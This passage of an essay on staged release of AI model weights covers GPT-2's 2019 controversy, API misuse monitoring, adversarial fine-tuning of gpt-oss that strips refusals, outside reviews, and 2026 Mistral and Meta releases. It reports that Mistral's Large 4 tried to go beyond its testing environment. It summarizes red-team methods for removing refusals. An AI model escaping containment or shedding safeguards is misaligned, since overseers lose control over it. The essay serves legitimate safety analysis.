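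Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, explained the first complaint on his blog, *Approximately Correct*. The well-known models ELMo and Google's BERT had already shown in 2018 how useful it was to train a large network on a lot of text and then adapt it to other tasks. Lipton found GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising". He expected any of dozens of equally strong laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, so he couldn't see what OpenAI achieved by withholding GPT-2. He did take the risk seriously, and had trained networks in 2015 that could write fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer.

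Lipton was harsher about the press coverage, which he thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated, because the big stories came out at the same moment as its blog post. Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and The Guardian told readers in a headline to brace for "the robot apocalypse". Anima Anandkumar, NVIDIA's director of machine-learning research, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought OpenAI and its critics might both be partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and the fake articles may really have alarmed them. But the company also often got attention for immature work, such as a finding covered in the New York Times that a program will learn the wrong behavior if it is rewarded for it.

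OpenAI had briefed selected journalists by email on condition that they published nothing before an agreed time. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called this a fairly normal way to announce something. Many researchers still resented that reporters had known about the model before them. One tweet Shevlane collected says that OpenAI made the right decision about the model but explained it in the wrong way to the wrong audience. Some of the anger was therefore about the announcement, and a developer could have staged a release without provoking that anger.

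### Shutting out academics

In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anandkumar also argued that withholding the model would hurt students and the academics with the fewest resources, and do little to stop malicious people from copying it. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, not a rigorous assessment. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model so that independent researchers could study those risks and look for ways to reduce them.

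Events supported this complaint better than the others. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that his group had asked OpenAI for access. OpenAI then offered only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights, and the group could not change how the program chose each word. The program picked only from a short list of the most likely next words, which makes text so predictable that a detector can easily spot it. Zellers wanted to study text that was harder to detect, so his group trained its own model. The two Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access. OpenAI's caution with researchers helped produce both Grover and the first successful open copy.

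Wider access would not necessarily have made the public safer. Shevlane asked Zellers how releasing a fake-news generator with a detector differed from releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that nobody should hand out machine guns, but said that researchers should be able to study them to design better defences. Shevlane replies in a footnote that taking a gun apart may not tell you how to stop a bullet. "Alexis", a doctoral student at Berkeley, favoured openness because it lets the whole field find out what a model can do, but he admitted, laughing, that by the time researchers learn that people can misuse a model, it is too late.

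Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, made a more ambitious case against withholding in that publication's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. People who know about photo editing are harder to fool with it, whereas knowing about a bomb protects no one from it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs partly because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what deceptive technologies can do.

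By that argument, the lurid headlines did some good, since millions of people learned from them that a computer could write a plausible news story. Zhang answered that people outside the field learn more from what others build with open models, such as a website of realistic faces that belong to nobody. He was less opposed to staging than his title suggests. He accepted that a short delay might make sense for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and proposed that OpenAI commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one.

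Zhang had to correct part of his case. He had looked at what he took to be GPT-2's unselected output and found it much worse than the published stories. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page, and Zhang added a note saying that the correct samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

### Replies from OpenAI and its supporters

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat that the company was being cautious because it wasn't very confident that people would do more good than harm with the model. Later that month OpenAI staff joined some of their most outspoken critics on a live panel, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

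Howard defended OpenAI. He thought academics were judging GPT-2 by its technical novelty, whereas the public cared about what it could do, and every layperson he had talked to was stunned. He had been warning about misuse of such models for some time, but few people took the risk seriously until OpenAI showed them an example. He also compared the delay to a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw helps others prepare before publishing the details.

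Howard then guessed that reproducing the model would cost up to about $100,000, so withholding it would probably give the world at least a couple of months to prepare. But he thought the likeliest attacker was a foreign government, which could easily find the money, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

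In reply to Zhang, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

By August some observers were judging the idea of staging separately from the way OpenAI had introduced it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had helped build Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staging had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that people who one day have to handle much more powerful systems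 will need historical examples, and that someone has to create them if none exist.

It is hard to know how many researchers thought the staged release was a publicity stunt. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode, reports that this was the main response in the news and on Twitter, but notes that Twitter favours angry posts.

OpenAI wanted attention, since it said it hoped to start a discussion, but the claim that it wanted little else is weak. Its staff had been asking people about the danger for much of 2018, before there was anything to publicise. Cameron told Shevlane that they had expected a painful reaction and "weren't naive" about it. He said so only afterwards, but it would have been strange for OpenAI to plan a publicity stunt that it expected to annoy the colleagues whose habits it hoped to change.

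### Why a warning sounds like a boast

To justify a staged release, a developer has to claim that its model can do something both new and risky. Shevlane points out that scientists earn credit for creating a powerful new ability, so anyone who announces such a danger is also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers were already sensitive about this, since many thought that company laboratories marketed their papers better and received more than their share of citations.

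A developer that stages a release can't avoid the charge of seeking publicity by playing down the advance, because critics will then ask why it is withholding the model.

Researchers also worried that too many grand claims would damage the whole field's reputation. If AI then disappoints the public, funding may dry up, as it has before. One researcher compared each exaggeration to credit-card debt that the industry would have to repay. In Shevlane's account, researchers were happy to tell the public that AI systems are unreliable, but much less happy to hear that rapid progress was itself a danger.

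A little probability shows how this suspicion weakens a warning. Let $d$ be the chance that a new model is dangerous, $t$ the chance that its developer gives a warning if it is, and $g$ the chance that the developer gives a warning even though the model is harmless, whether by mistake or for publicity. Someone who hears the warning should then put the chance of danger at

$$\frac{dt}{dt+(1-d)g}.$$

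Suppose 5% of models are dangerous and developers warn about 90% of the dangerous ones. If the audience believes developers also warn about 5% of harmless models, a warning should raise its estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to 49%. If it believes they warn about half of harmless models, the same warning about the same model should raise the estimate only to 9%.

A developer could normally show its sincerity by giving something up. OpenAI gave up some of the use that other researchers would have made of GPT-2. But withholding the model also made it famous, so critics could reasonably doubt that OpenAI had lost anything on balance.

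### What developers did afterwards

OpenAI presented its next language model very differently. It published no blog post to introduce the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and left the authors to announce it on Twitter. The lead author's tweet said that larger models could "often (but not always)" carry out tasks from an instruction and a few examples. Cameron told Shevlane that the responsible course was to "release just a really big, dull paper". The authors filled it with graphs, discussed the model's weaknesses, and gave examples of its writing less prominence than GPT-2's unicorn story had received.

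Cameron attributed the dull paper, and the months of delay before it, to worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. A striking demonstration might encourage other laboratories to hurry. The low-key release may also have been a response to the criticism of 2019, but he didn't mention that. The quiet ended when customers began showing off what GPT-3 could do through the API.

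If NVIDIA withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad press, as Cameron believed, it feared looking reckless, whereas the critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating. A company that published a large model risked the first charge, and one that warned about its model risked the second. Saying little and publishing no weights avoided both. It also left academics with less than OpenAI had given them. Anandkumar had criticised OpenAI for keeping its largest model from researchers, and six months later her own employer published no version of Megatron's weights at all. (She may have had no say in it.)

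Facebook withheld its poker program, Pluribus, reportedly because online players could have used it to cheat. Shevlane describes this decision, and similar ones at Google and Microsoft, as quiet.

The earlier decision model can include the cost of criticism. If staging costs a developer $k$ in reputation, its advantage over publishing at once becomes

$$pq(H-V)-c-k,$$

which is $1.25-k$ with the invented numbers used before. A loss of 1.25 would cancel the advantage. A loss of only 0.53 would be enough to make an API the better choice, even if the API earned nothing, provided that it drew no such criticism. So the charge of hype could have changed the decision of a developer that was only mildly in favour of staging.

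There is little direct evidence that the charge deterred developers from staging releases. No developer seems to have named the criticism as its reason for not staging one. Altman's 2022 email to the board about an open model, as Willison quotes it, does not mention the criticism either. And OpenAI, which had received most of the criticism, staged the release of CLIP less than two years after GPT-2. "Robin", of its policy team, told Shevlane that it did so for "basically the same reasons as GPT-2". OpenAI said much less about the danger of CLIP, and the release caused no comparable controversy. Developers probably learned to avoid public warnings more than to avoid staging.

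### GPT-2 as a cautionary tale

Clark returned to the episode in 2024, when he was working at Anthropic, a rival AI company. In passages Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he still expects well-founded forecasts of AI risk to come true eventually, but he thinks people like him have "a poor record" of judging the timing, scale and severity of the harm. He compares this to a saying among financial traders that the market can stay irrational for longer than you can stay solvent, which means that an investor can be right and still go bankrupt by acting too early.

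He considered this a serious problem when people used imagined future risks to justify present policies. He was especially wary of giving governments new powers, because governments rarely give powers back. He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's effects on society and measure what AI systems can do.

Lipton had alleged that GPT-2 was ordinary and the press campaign unwarranted, whereas Clark's concession was about confidence and timing. His point is a weaker objection to staged release than to a permanent restriction, because a developer that stages its release can correct a false alarm by publishing the next version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But if a developer raises the alarm several models too early, fewer people will listen when it has better grounds, because each false alarm raises the public's estimate of $g$.

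When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, people complaining online about AI hype were already citing "GPT-2 too dangerous" as an early entry in a long list of overblown warnings. The precedent is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was dangerous. The two decisions also differed, because OpenAI was delaying a release of weights that it could not take back, while Anthropic kept control of its model and could later change who used it.

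## What the stages revealed, and the tests that took their place

OpenAI's staff found very little misuse of GPT-2 while they were releasing it in stages, which bears on whether the company's warning about the model was overblown. The finding helped OpenAI justify publishing the full model, but it may also have made staged release look like a lot of work for little evidence. A developer could have dropped the practice for that reason alone, even if it had no product to sell and didn't mind bad press.

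### What OpenAI looked for in 2019

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: people with little skill who might just be curious, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and the most capable, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as government hackers. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns before. They treated public discussion as an early sign of what people might be building in private.

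Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, though less by mid-May. They showed little understanding of the technology, and OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion. By November it had found a few explicit plans and some discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code.

This method was better suited to observing amateurs than governments. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to monitoring state-backed groups, which even experts find hard to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not say what for.

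OpenAI learned more from its university partners. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model picked up the ideology of each fairly quickly. Fine-tuning also made the model's text much harder for Grover's detector to recognise.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 versions with each of the three larger models, picked the most readable few and asked people whether the stories were credible. People said yes about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% of the time for the two largest models, a rate statistically similar to that for the real articles.

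Kreps and McCain then repeated the experiment without picking the best samples by hand, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, and it mainly improved the best samples, not the average ones. OpenAI's last decision was whether to publish the full model, and this result suggested that doing so would add less risk than the August release had.

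The results on detection were less comforting. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. An accuracy of 95% is too low when machine-written posts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts were written by people.

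In the same August post, OpenAI wrote that the research on credibility made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter model that day.

Most of the useful findings came from experiments rather than from watching what the public did. OpenAI's partners could study the full model before its release, so they didn't need the public to have a smaller one. The stages helped mostly by giving the partners time. OpenAI could have given them the same time by publishing nothing until they finished, but other researchers would then have had no version to study.

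### How much a quiet nine months proves

OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights for several reasons, which it simplified in its 2024 comments to the US government by writing that the absence of significant misuse "gave us the confidence" to do so. Solaiman and colleagues had also credited the good uses people found for the smaller versions, such as code completion tools, and "Cameron" told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had played a part.

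One interpretation of the lack of misuse is that OpenAI had overstated the danger. On this view, most of the people it feared lacked the interest or ability to misuse the model, and the headlines had frightened people about a model that could do little harm. Another is that the process worked as intended. OpenAI had said it was unsure of the danger, looked for misuse, found none and published the model.

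It can be true both that GPT-2 was never a serious danger and that its staged release worked, since a process for correcting false alarms can succeed only if some alarms are false. But people who hold the first view would skip the stages for the next model, while people who hold the second would repeat them.

Both interpretations also assume that OpenAI would have noticed serious misuse. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that a model has serious potential for misuse, and $q$ the chance that monitoring would reveal it if so. If the monitors find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the chance becomes

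$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$, the initial estimate that a problem exists, is 0.3. If monitoring has a chance $q$ of 0.3 of revealing the problem, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to $0.21/0.91$, or 0.23. If $q$ is 0.8, the estimate falls to $0.06/0.76$, or 0.08. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $q$ for GPT-2, but $q$ was surely lower for governments than for amateurs. If OpenAI had only a 5% chance of spotting a state-backed group, seeing none should have lowered its estimate only from 0.30 to 0.29.

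GPT-2's release had three quiet intervals, but the later ones added less evidence than a simple calculation suggests. With $q$ at 0.3 for each, the three would lower the estimate to 0.13 if they had been independent. But OpenAI watched much the same kinds of places throughout, so a spammer who stayed off those forums in May would probably have stayed off them in August too.

Evidence from the small model is weaker still when applied to the large one. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of the misuse of a small model, but only half of all dangerous large models have a small version that anyone would bother to misuse. Then $q$ for the large model is 0.4, and finding no misuse lowers the estimate to 0.20.

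The quiet nine months were some evidence that low-skilled people would not quickly misuse GPT-2, which is roughly what Solaiman and colleagues concluded. They were poor evidence about what governments would do. OpenAI had probably overstated the immediate danger from amateurs, but its monitoring was too weak to show much more.

OpenAI's staff do not seem to have concluded that staging was useless. In August 2019 the company expected staged release, together with sharing models with research partners, to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". It also released CLIP in stages in 2021, so a disappointing result with GPT-2 had probably not discouraged it. But by then OpenAI had found a much better way to observe how people used a model, if that was the purpose of staging.

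### What OpenAI saw through the API

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that in its first 21 months of selling access to GPT-3 and related models, the company detected and stopped hundreds of users trying to misuse GPT-3. With GPT-2, it had found a few plans for misuse on public forums.

The kinds of misuse surprised OpenAI as well. It had prepared for misleading political content and for malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It had not expected so many people to use GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies. OpenAI would probably have missed most of this if people had been running the model on their own machines, because a company selling dubious medical products has no reason to say publicly which model wrote its advertisements.

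OpenAI also learned from a trial with a few customers that limiting how much text GPT-3 could produce at once had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It had set the limits because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles written by people. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. The Cornell experiments of 2019 had used news articles, so they would not have revealed this.

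The account has gaps. OpenAI did not publish how many attempts it missed or how much harm the hundreds of users had done, and said only that it was exploring ways to share such statistics. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. Because it was writing about its own product, it also had a reason to make the monitoring sound effective. But it is unlikely to have invented the racist role-play it reported, since that made the product look bad.

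The API also let outsiders study harm without waiting for a staged release. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) examined what extremists might do with GPT-3. It came from the same Middlebury centre that had fine-tuned GPT-2.

The API had raised $q$ and let OpenAI act on what it saw. A developer willing to keep its weights private no longer had much reason to publish them in stages to gather evidence about misuse. One that meant to give the weights away had to find that evidence before the release.

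### Testing gpt-oss before its release

In its 2024 comments, OpenAI had proposed that a developer should test its strongest model before publishing the weights, including versions it has modified as an attacker might. OpenAI followed this approach in 2025 with gpt-oss, its return to open-weight language models after its rivals had published strong ones.

OpenAI first planned to release the model by the end of June. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that Altman delayed it because the research team had made unexpected progress. In July, a week before the new launch date, he delayed it again, this time for safety. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to run more tests and review high-risk areas, and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. He didn't yet know how long the tests and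 review would take.

The safety delay lasted about three weeks, and nobody outside had a smaller version to try in the meantime.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test. The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then did to gpt-oss what such an attacker might do.

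The team first set out to remove the refusals of dangerous requests that OpenAI had trained into gpt-oss. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and the training program reinforces whatever earned a high score, and they gave high scores for complying. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Developers can therefore rely very little on refusals trained into a model whose weights they release.

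Next they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The biology version practised using a web browser and answering specialist questions. In early trials it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, a stronger OpenAI model, to put mistakes into real procedures for it to find.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, High means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team couldn't test that directly, so it used exams on related skills and compared the scores with those of experts:

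| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Things people learn by working in the field | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published procedures | 54% | Below the experts |
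| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The results on the long-form questions show why the team had to modify the model. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would have missed this ability.

The hacking version improved much less. Its team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, its gains over ordinary gpt-oss were within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts it three percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored 0% without hints.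 (The paper and the model card disagree about whether hints helped, perhaps because the paper tested a near-final version.)

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts might deter someone who is attacking a live system and doesn't want to be noticed, but it wouldn't deter someone with money who is searching public code for flaws.

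The model failed mostly because it wasted time, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising ideas, problems that had little to do with hacking. These tend to fade as models improve generally, so the result was reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about its successors. The team warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

### Comparisons with other models

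OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had already judged to be below High. In the paper's tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other main biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

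The comparison with R1 mattered because OpenAI was asking how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. When two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out partway through the testing, OpenAI added them to the comparison. It found that on most biology tests, some open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The company concluded that its release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

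This comparison is in one way too hard on gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for harm and so underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make the rivals. But judging each model only against what is already available can miss a gradual rise in danger. If ten developers each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last, none of them adds much, yet the tenth model scores 30 points higher than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers also have to consider the absolute level of danger.

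The arrival of new rivals also resembles GPT-2's last stage, when copies had made it less useful for OpenAI to hold back the weights. The gpt-oss delay was short, but competitors still changed one of the answers during it.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its method. It showed them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. In response, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to have a test whose answers, unlike ProtocolQA's, were not already online.

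METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and counted five of its six urgent ones as implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes this decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them.

This omission matters because the verdict was fairly close. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3 and gpt-oss were both below High therefore depended heavily on one skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. o3 later fell short on TroubleshootingBench too, but that test measures much the same skill. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly,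 but OpenAI refused because no other test measured the skill so well. Outsiders can see the scores and argue about the tests, but they can't see the threshold for High.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison with the unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Even so, the reviewers got OpenAI to add data and tests before it made its decision. This was a large improvement on 2019, when GPT-2's critics complained that OpenAI had published only a list of worries.

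*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI had fine-tuned only the larger one for harm, presumably reasoning that if the stronger model was safe enough, the weaker one was too. This reasoning is sensible for biology, where knowledge matters a lot, because the larger model scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (80.1% versus 71.5%).

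There was then no safety reason to publish the smaller model first. But many more people can use the smaller model, because it runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a test of a model's best performance does not account for how many people can use it.

### What testing and staging each miss

Developers can test the model that worries them before they release it. In 2019, public use of a small version of GPT-2 could not reveal an ability that only the largest version had.

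Testing also lets developers look for dangers before anyone is harmed. If the worst likely outcome is more spam, a developer can reasonably publish a weak model, watch for abuse and then reconsider. With biological weapons, the first clear case of misuse might be a catastrophe, and no responsible developer would want to learn of the risk that way. As models improved and developers began to worry about harms worse than fake news, watching for actual harm became less acceptable as a way to assess risk.

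But testers mostly find what they think to look for. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking, the two areas where it thought an attacker had a plausible chance of reaching High. A similar exercise in 2020 would probably have concentrated on political disinformation, and might well have missed the medical spam. Testers also learn little about how many people will want to misuse a model, or whether banks and social networks will cope with the misuse.

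The tests also measure a model with the tools and training methods available at the time. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the aim of the gpt-oss study as a rough "upper bound" on the harm an adversary could do. But according to the model card, the scores on hacking challenges are probably lower bounds on the model's ability, since better tools or methods could raise them. The paper lists several things the team didn't try, including putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training, and people who download the weights have years to try them.

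A staged release of gpt-oss might have exposed some of these problems, but only if people misused it in public. OpenAI can't see what people do with gpt-oss on their own computers, just as it couldn't with GPT-2. Developers who release open weights often get very little evidence from real use that could replace an imperfect test.

Testing of this kind helps explain why OpenAI didn't go back to staging in 2025, though it came years too late to explain why the company stopped staging its language models in 2020. If the tests had put gpt-oss at High, OpenAI would have had good reason to withhold the larger model altogether. Once its safety group decided that the model was below High, the company had no stated danger to justify a wait.

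## Whether staged release of weights could return

In October 2026 the French company Mistral offered a new model, Large 4, through its API for 23 days before publishing the weights, while outsiders tested its hacking ability at Mistral's request. Meta published the weights of a small model that August and of a much larger one in October. Both cases resemble GPT-2's release in some ways, and they came when open models had become so good at hacking that developers had a serious reason to wait.

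### How long a developer could wait

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates roughly indicate how long a company with a leading model could withhold its weights before someone else published an equivalent. OpenAI took almost nine months to release GPT-2 in full, which would now be too slow.

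A company behind the frontier has less time to stage a release. Suppose open models trail the best closed models by $L$ months, and the company finishes a model that is $m$ months behind the best closed one. If other open developers keep up their pace, they will publish an equivalent model in about $L-m$ months.

| Distance behind the best closed model | Time left if open models trail by 4 months | Time left if they trail by 7 months |
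|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | None | 3 months |

Given the four-month lag, a developer that far behind the frontier gains almost nothing by delaying release, because the public already has an equivalent model or will soon get one. Many companies that publish weights are in roughly that position. Companies at the frontier have the most to withhold, but they can also earn the most by selling access, and they mostly keep the weights of their best models private permanently. Staged release needs a developer that leads the field and still wants to publish its weights, as OpenAI did in 2019, and such developers are rare in late 2026.

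The estimates are averages, and a model that trails in general ability may still lead in one dangerous skill. The gap also includes any time other developers choose to wait, so it would grow if several began staging their releases.

A developer with four months could not learn much from four releases, because the three intervals between them would each last about 40 days, close to the minimum Solaiman gave for serious research on social effects. It would probably learn more from two releases with one longer interval.

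### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. When Mistral opened the preview on 6 October, it promised to release the weights by the end of the month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October. Mistral released them on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

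The gap was partly for security testing. Mistral wrote that until the release, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would try to misuse the model in realistic settings, using a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Giving them this version was sensible because a hostile user who has the weights can train a model's refusals away, as OpenAI's team did with gpt-oss.

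Large 4 was also unfinished. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* ("Le Chonk" is Mistral's nickname for the model) quotes Mistral saying that the reinforcement learning behind the preview was "still in flight". Mistral might have waited a few weeks to release the weights even if it had seen no danger.

According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment before its release. He said the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. Mistral can contain the model only on its own computers, so people who download the weights have to contain it themselves.

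Mistral kept training Large 4 throughout the wait. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed computer commands, rose from 28% to 41%, and its average refusal rate on malicious cyber requests rose from 95% to 97%. The public therefore received a stronger model than the one outsiders had started testing, whereas OpenAI's partners in 2019 could study the finished GPT-2.

When Mistral published the weights, it reported that security companies had tested how well the model reproduces and patches vulnerabilities. Customers want those abilities, but reproducing vulnerabilities also helps attackers, so a good result is not entirely reassuring.

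The wait probably did little to keep hacking tools from attackers. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws, Mistral gave Large 4's score as 51%. Two Chinese open-weight models did better in the same comparison, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57%. (DeepSeek's version carries the number 1017, which may mean that it dates from 17 October, partway through Mistral's wait.)

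Large 4 led every other model on one test, in which a model reproduces a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patches it. It scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Their low scores reflect the limits their developers set, so the test doesn't show how Large 4's skill compares with theirs.

A "preview" or "experimental" label doesn't always mean a developer is withholding weights. DeepSeek, for example, announced its experimental model V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and published the weights the same day.

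### Meta's small model, then a larger one

Meta followed the order of GPT-2's release more closely. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that in August 2026 Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would do the same for a version of its more advanced Muse Spark "in the coming weeks". CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* describes how Meta launched Muse Spark in April but kept its weights private, then published them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open.

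Meta had therefore published weaker weights while it already had a stronger model and planned to publish that one too. But it does not seem to have cited danger as its reason for the two months between releases. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open, and checked it against its thresholds for severe risks. It does not mention anything Meta learned from Glimmer.

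Mark Zuckerberg claimed in September that Meta had postponed Muse by several months for safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was referring to a delay in the model's launch, not a pause between two releases of weights.

Meta had a better source of evidence than Glimmer, because people had used Muse Spark on Meta's own systems for six months. A company can watch for misuse there, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, before deciding whether to publish the weights. It would learn less about people who avoid hosted services because they don't want to be watched.

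By October, Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open the weights. Three days before Muse Spark Open came out, Meta unveiled two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

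Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Zuckerberg had hinted at this in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

If Meta keeps waiting to publish each model until it has a better one, the public will get each one late. That may make the releases safer, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would do the same thing. Outsiders could more easily tell which motive Meta had if it named the risk it was worried about and said what would have to change before it published.

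### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

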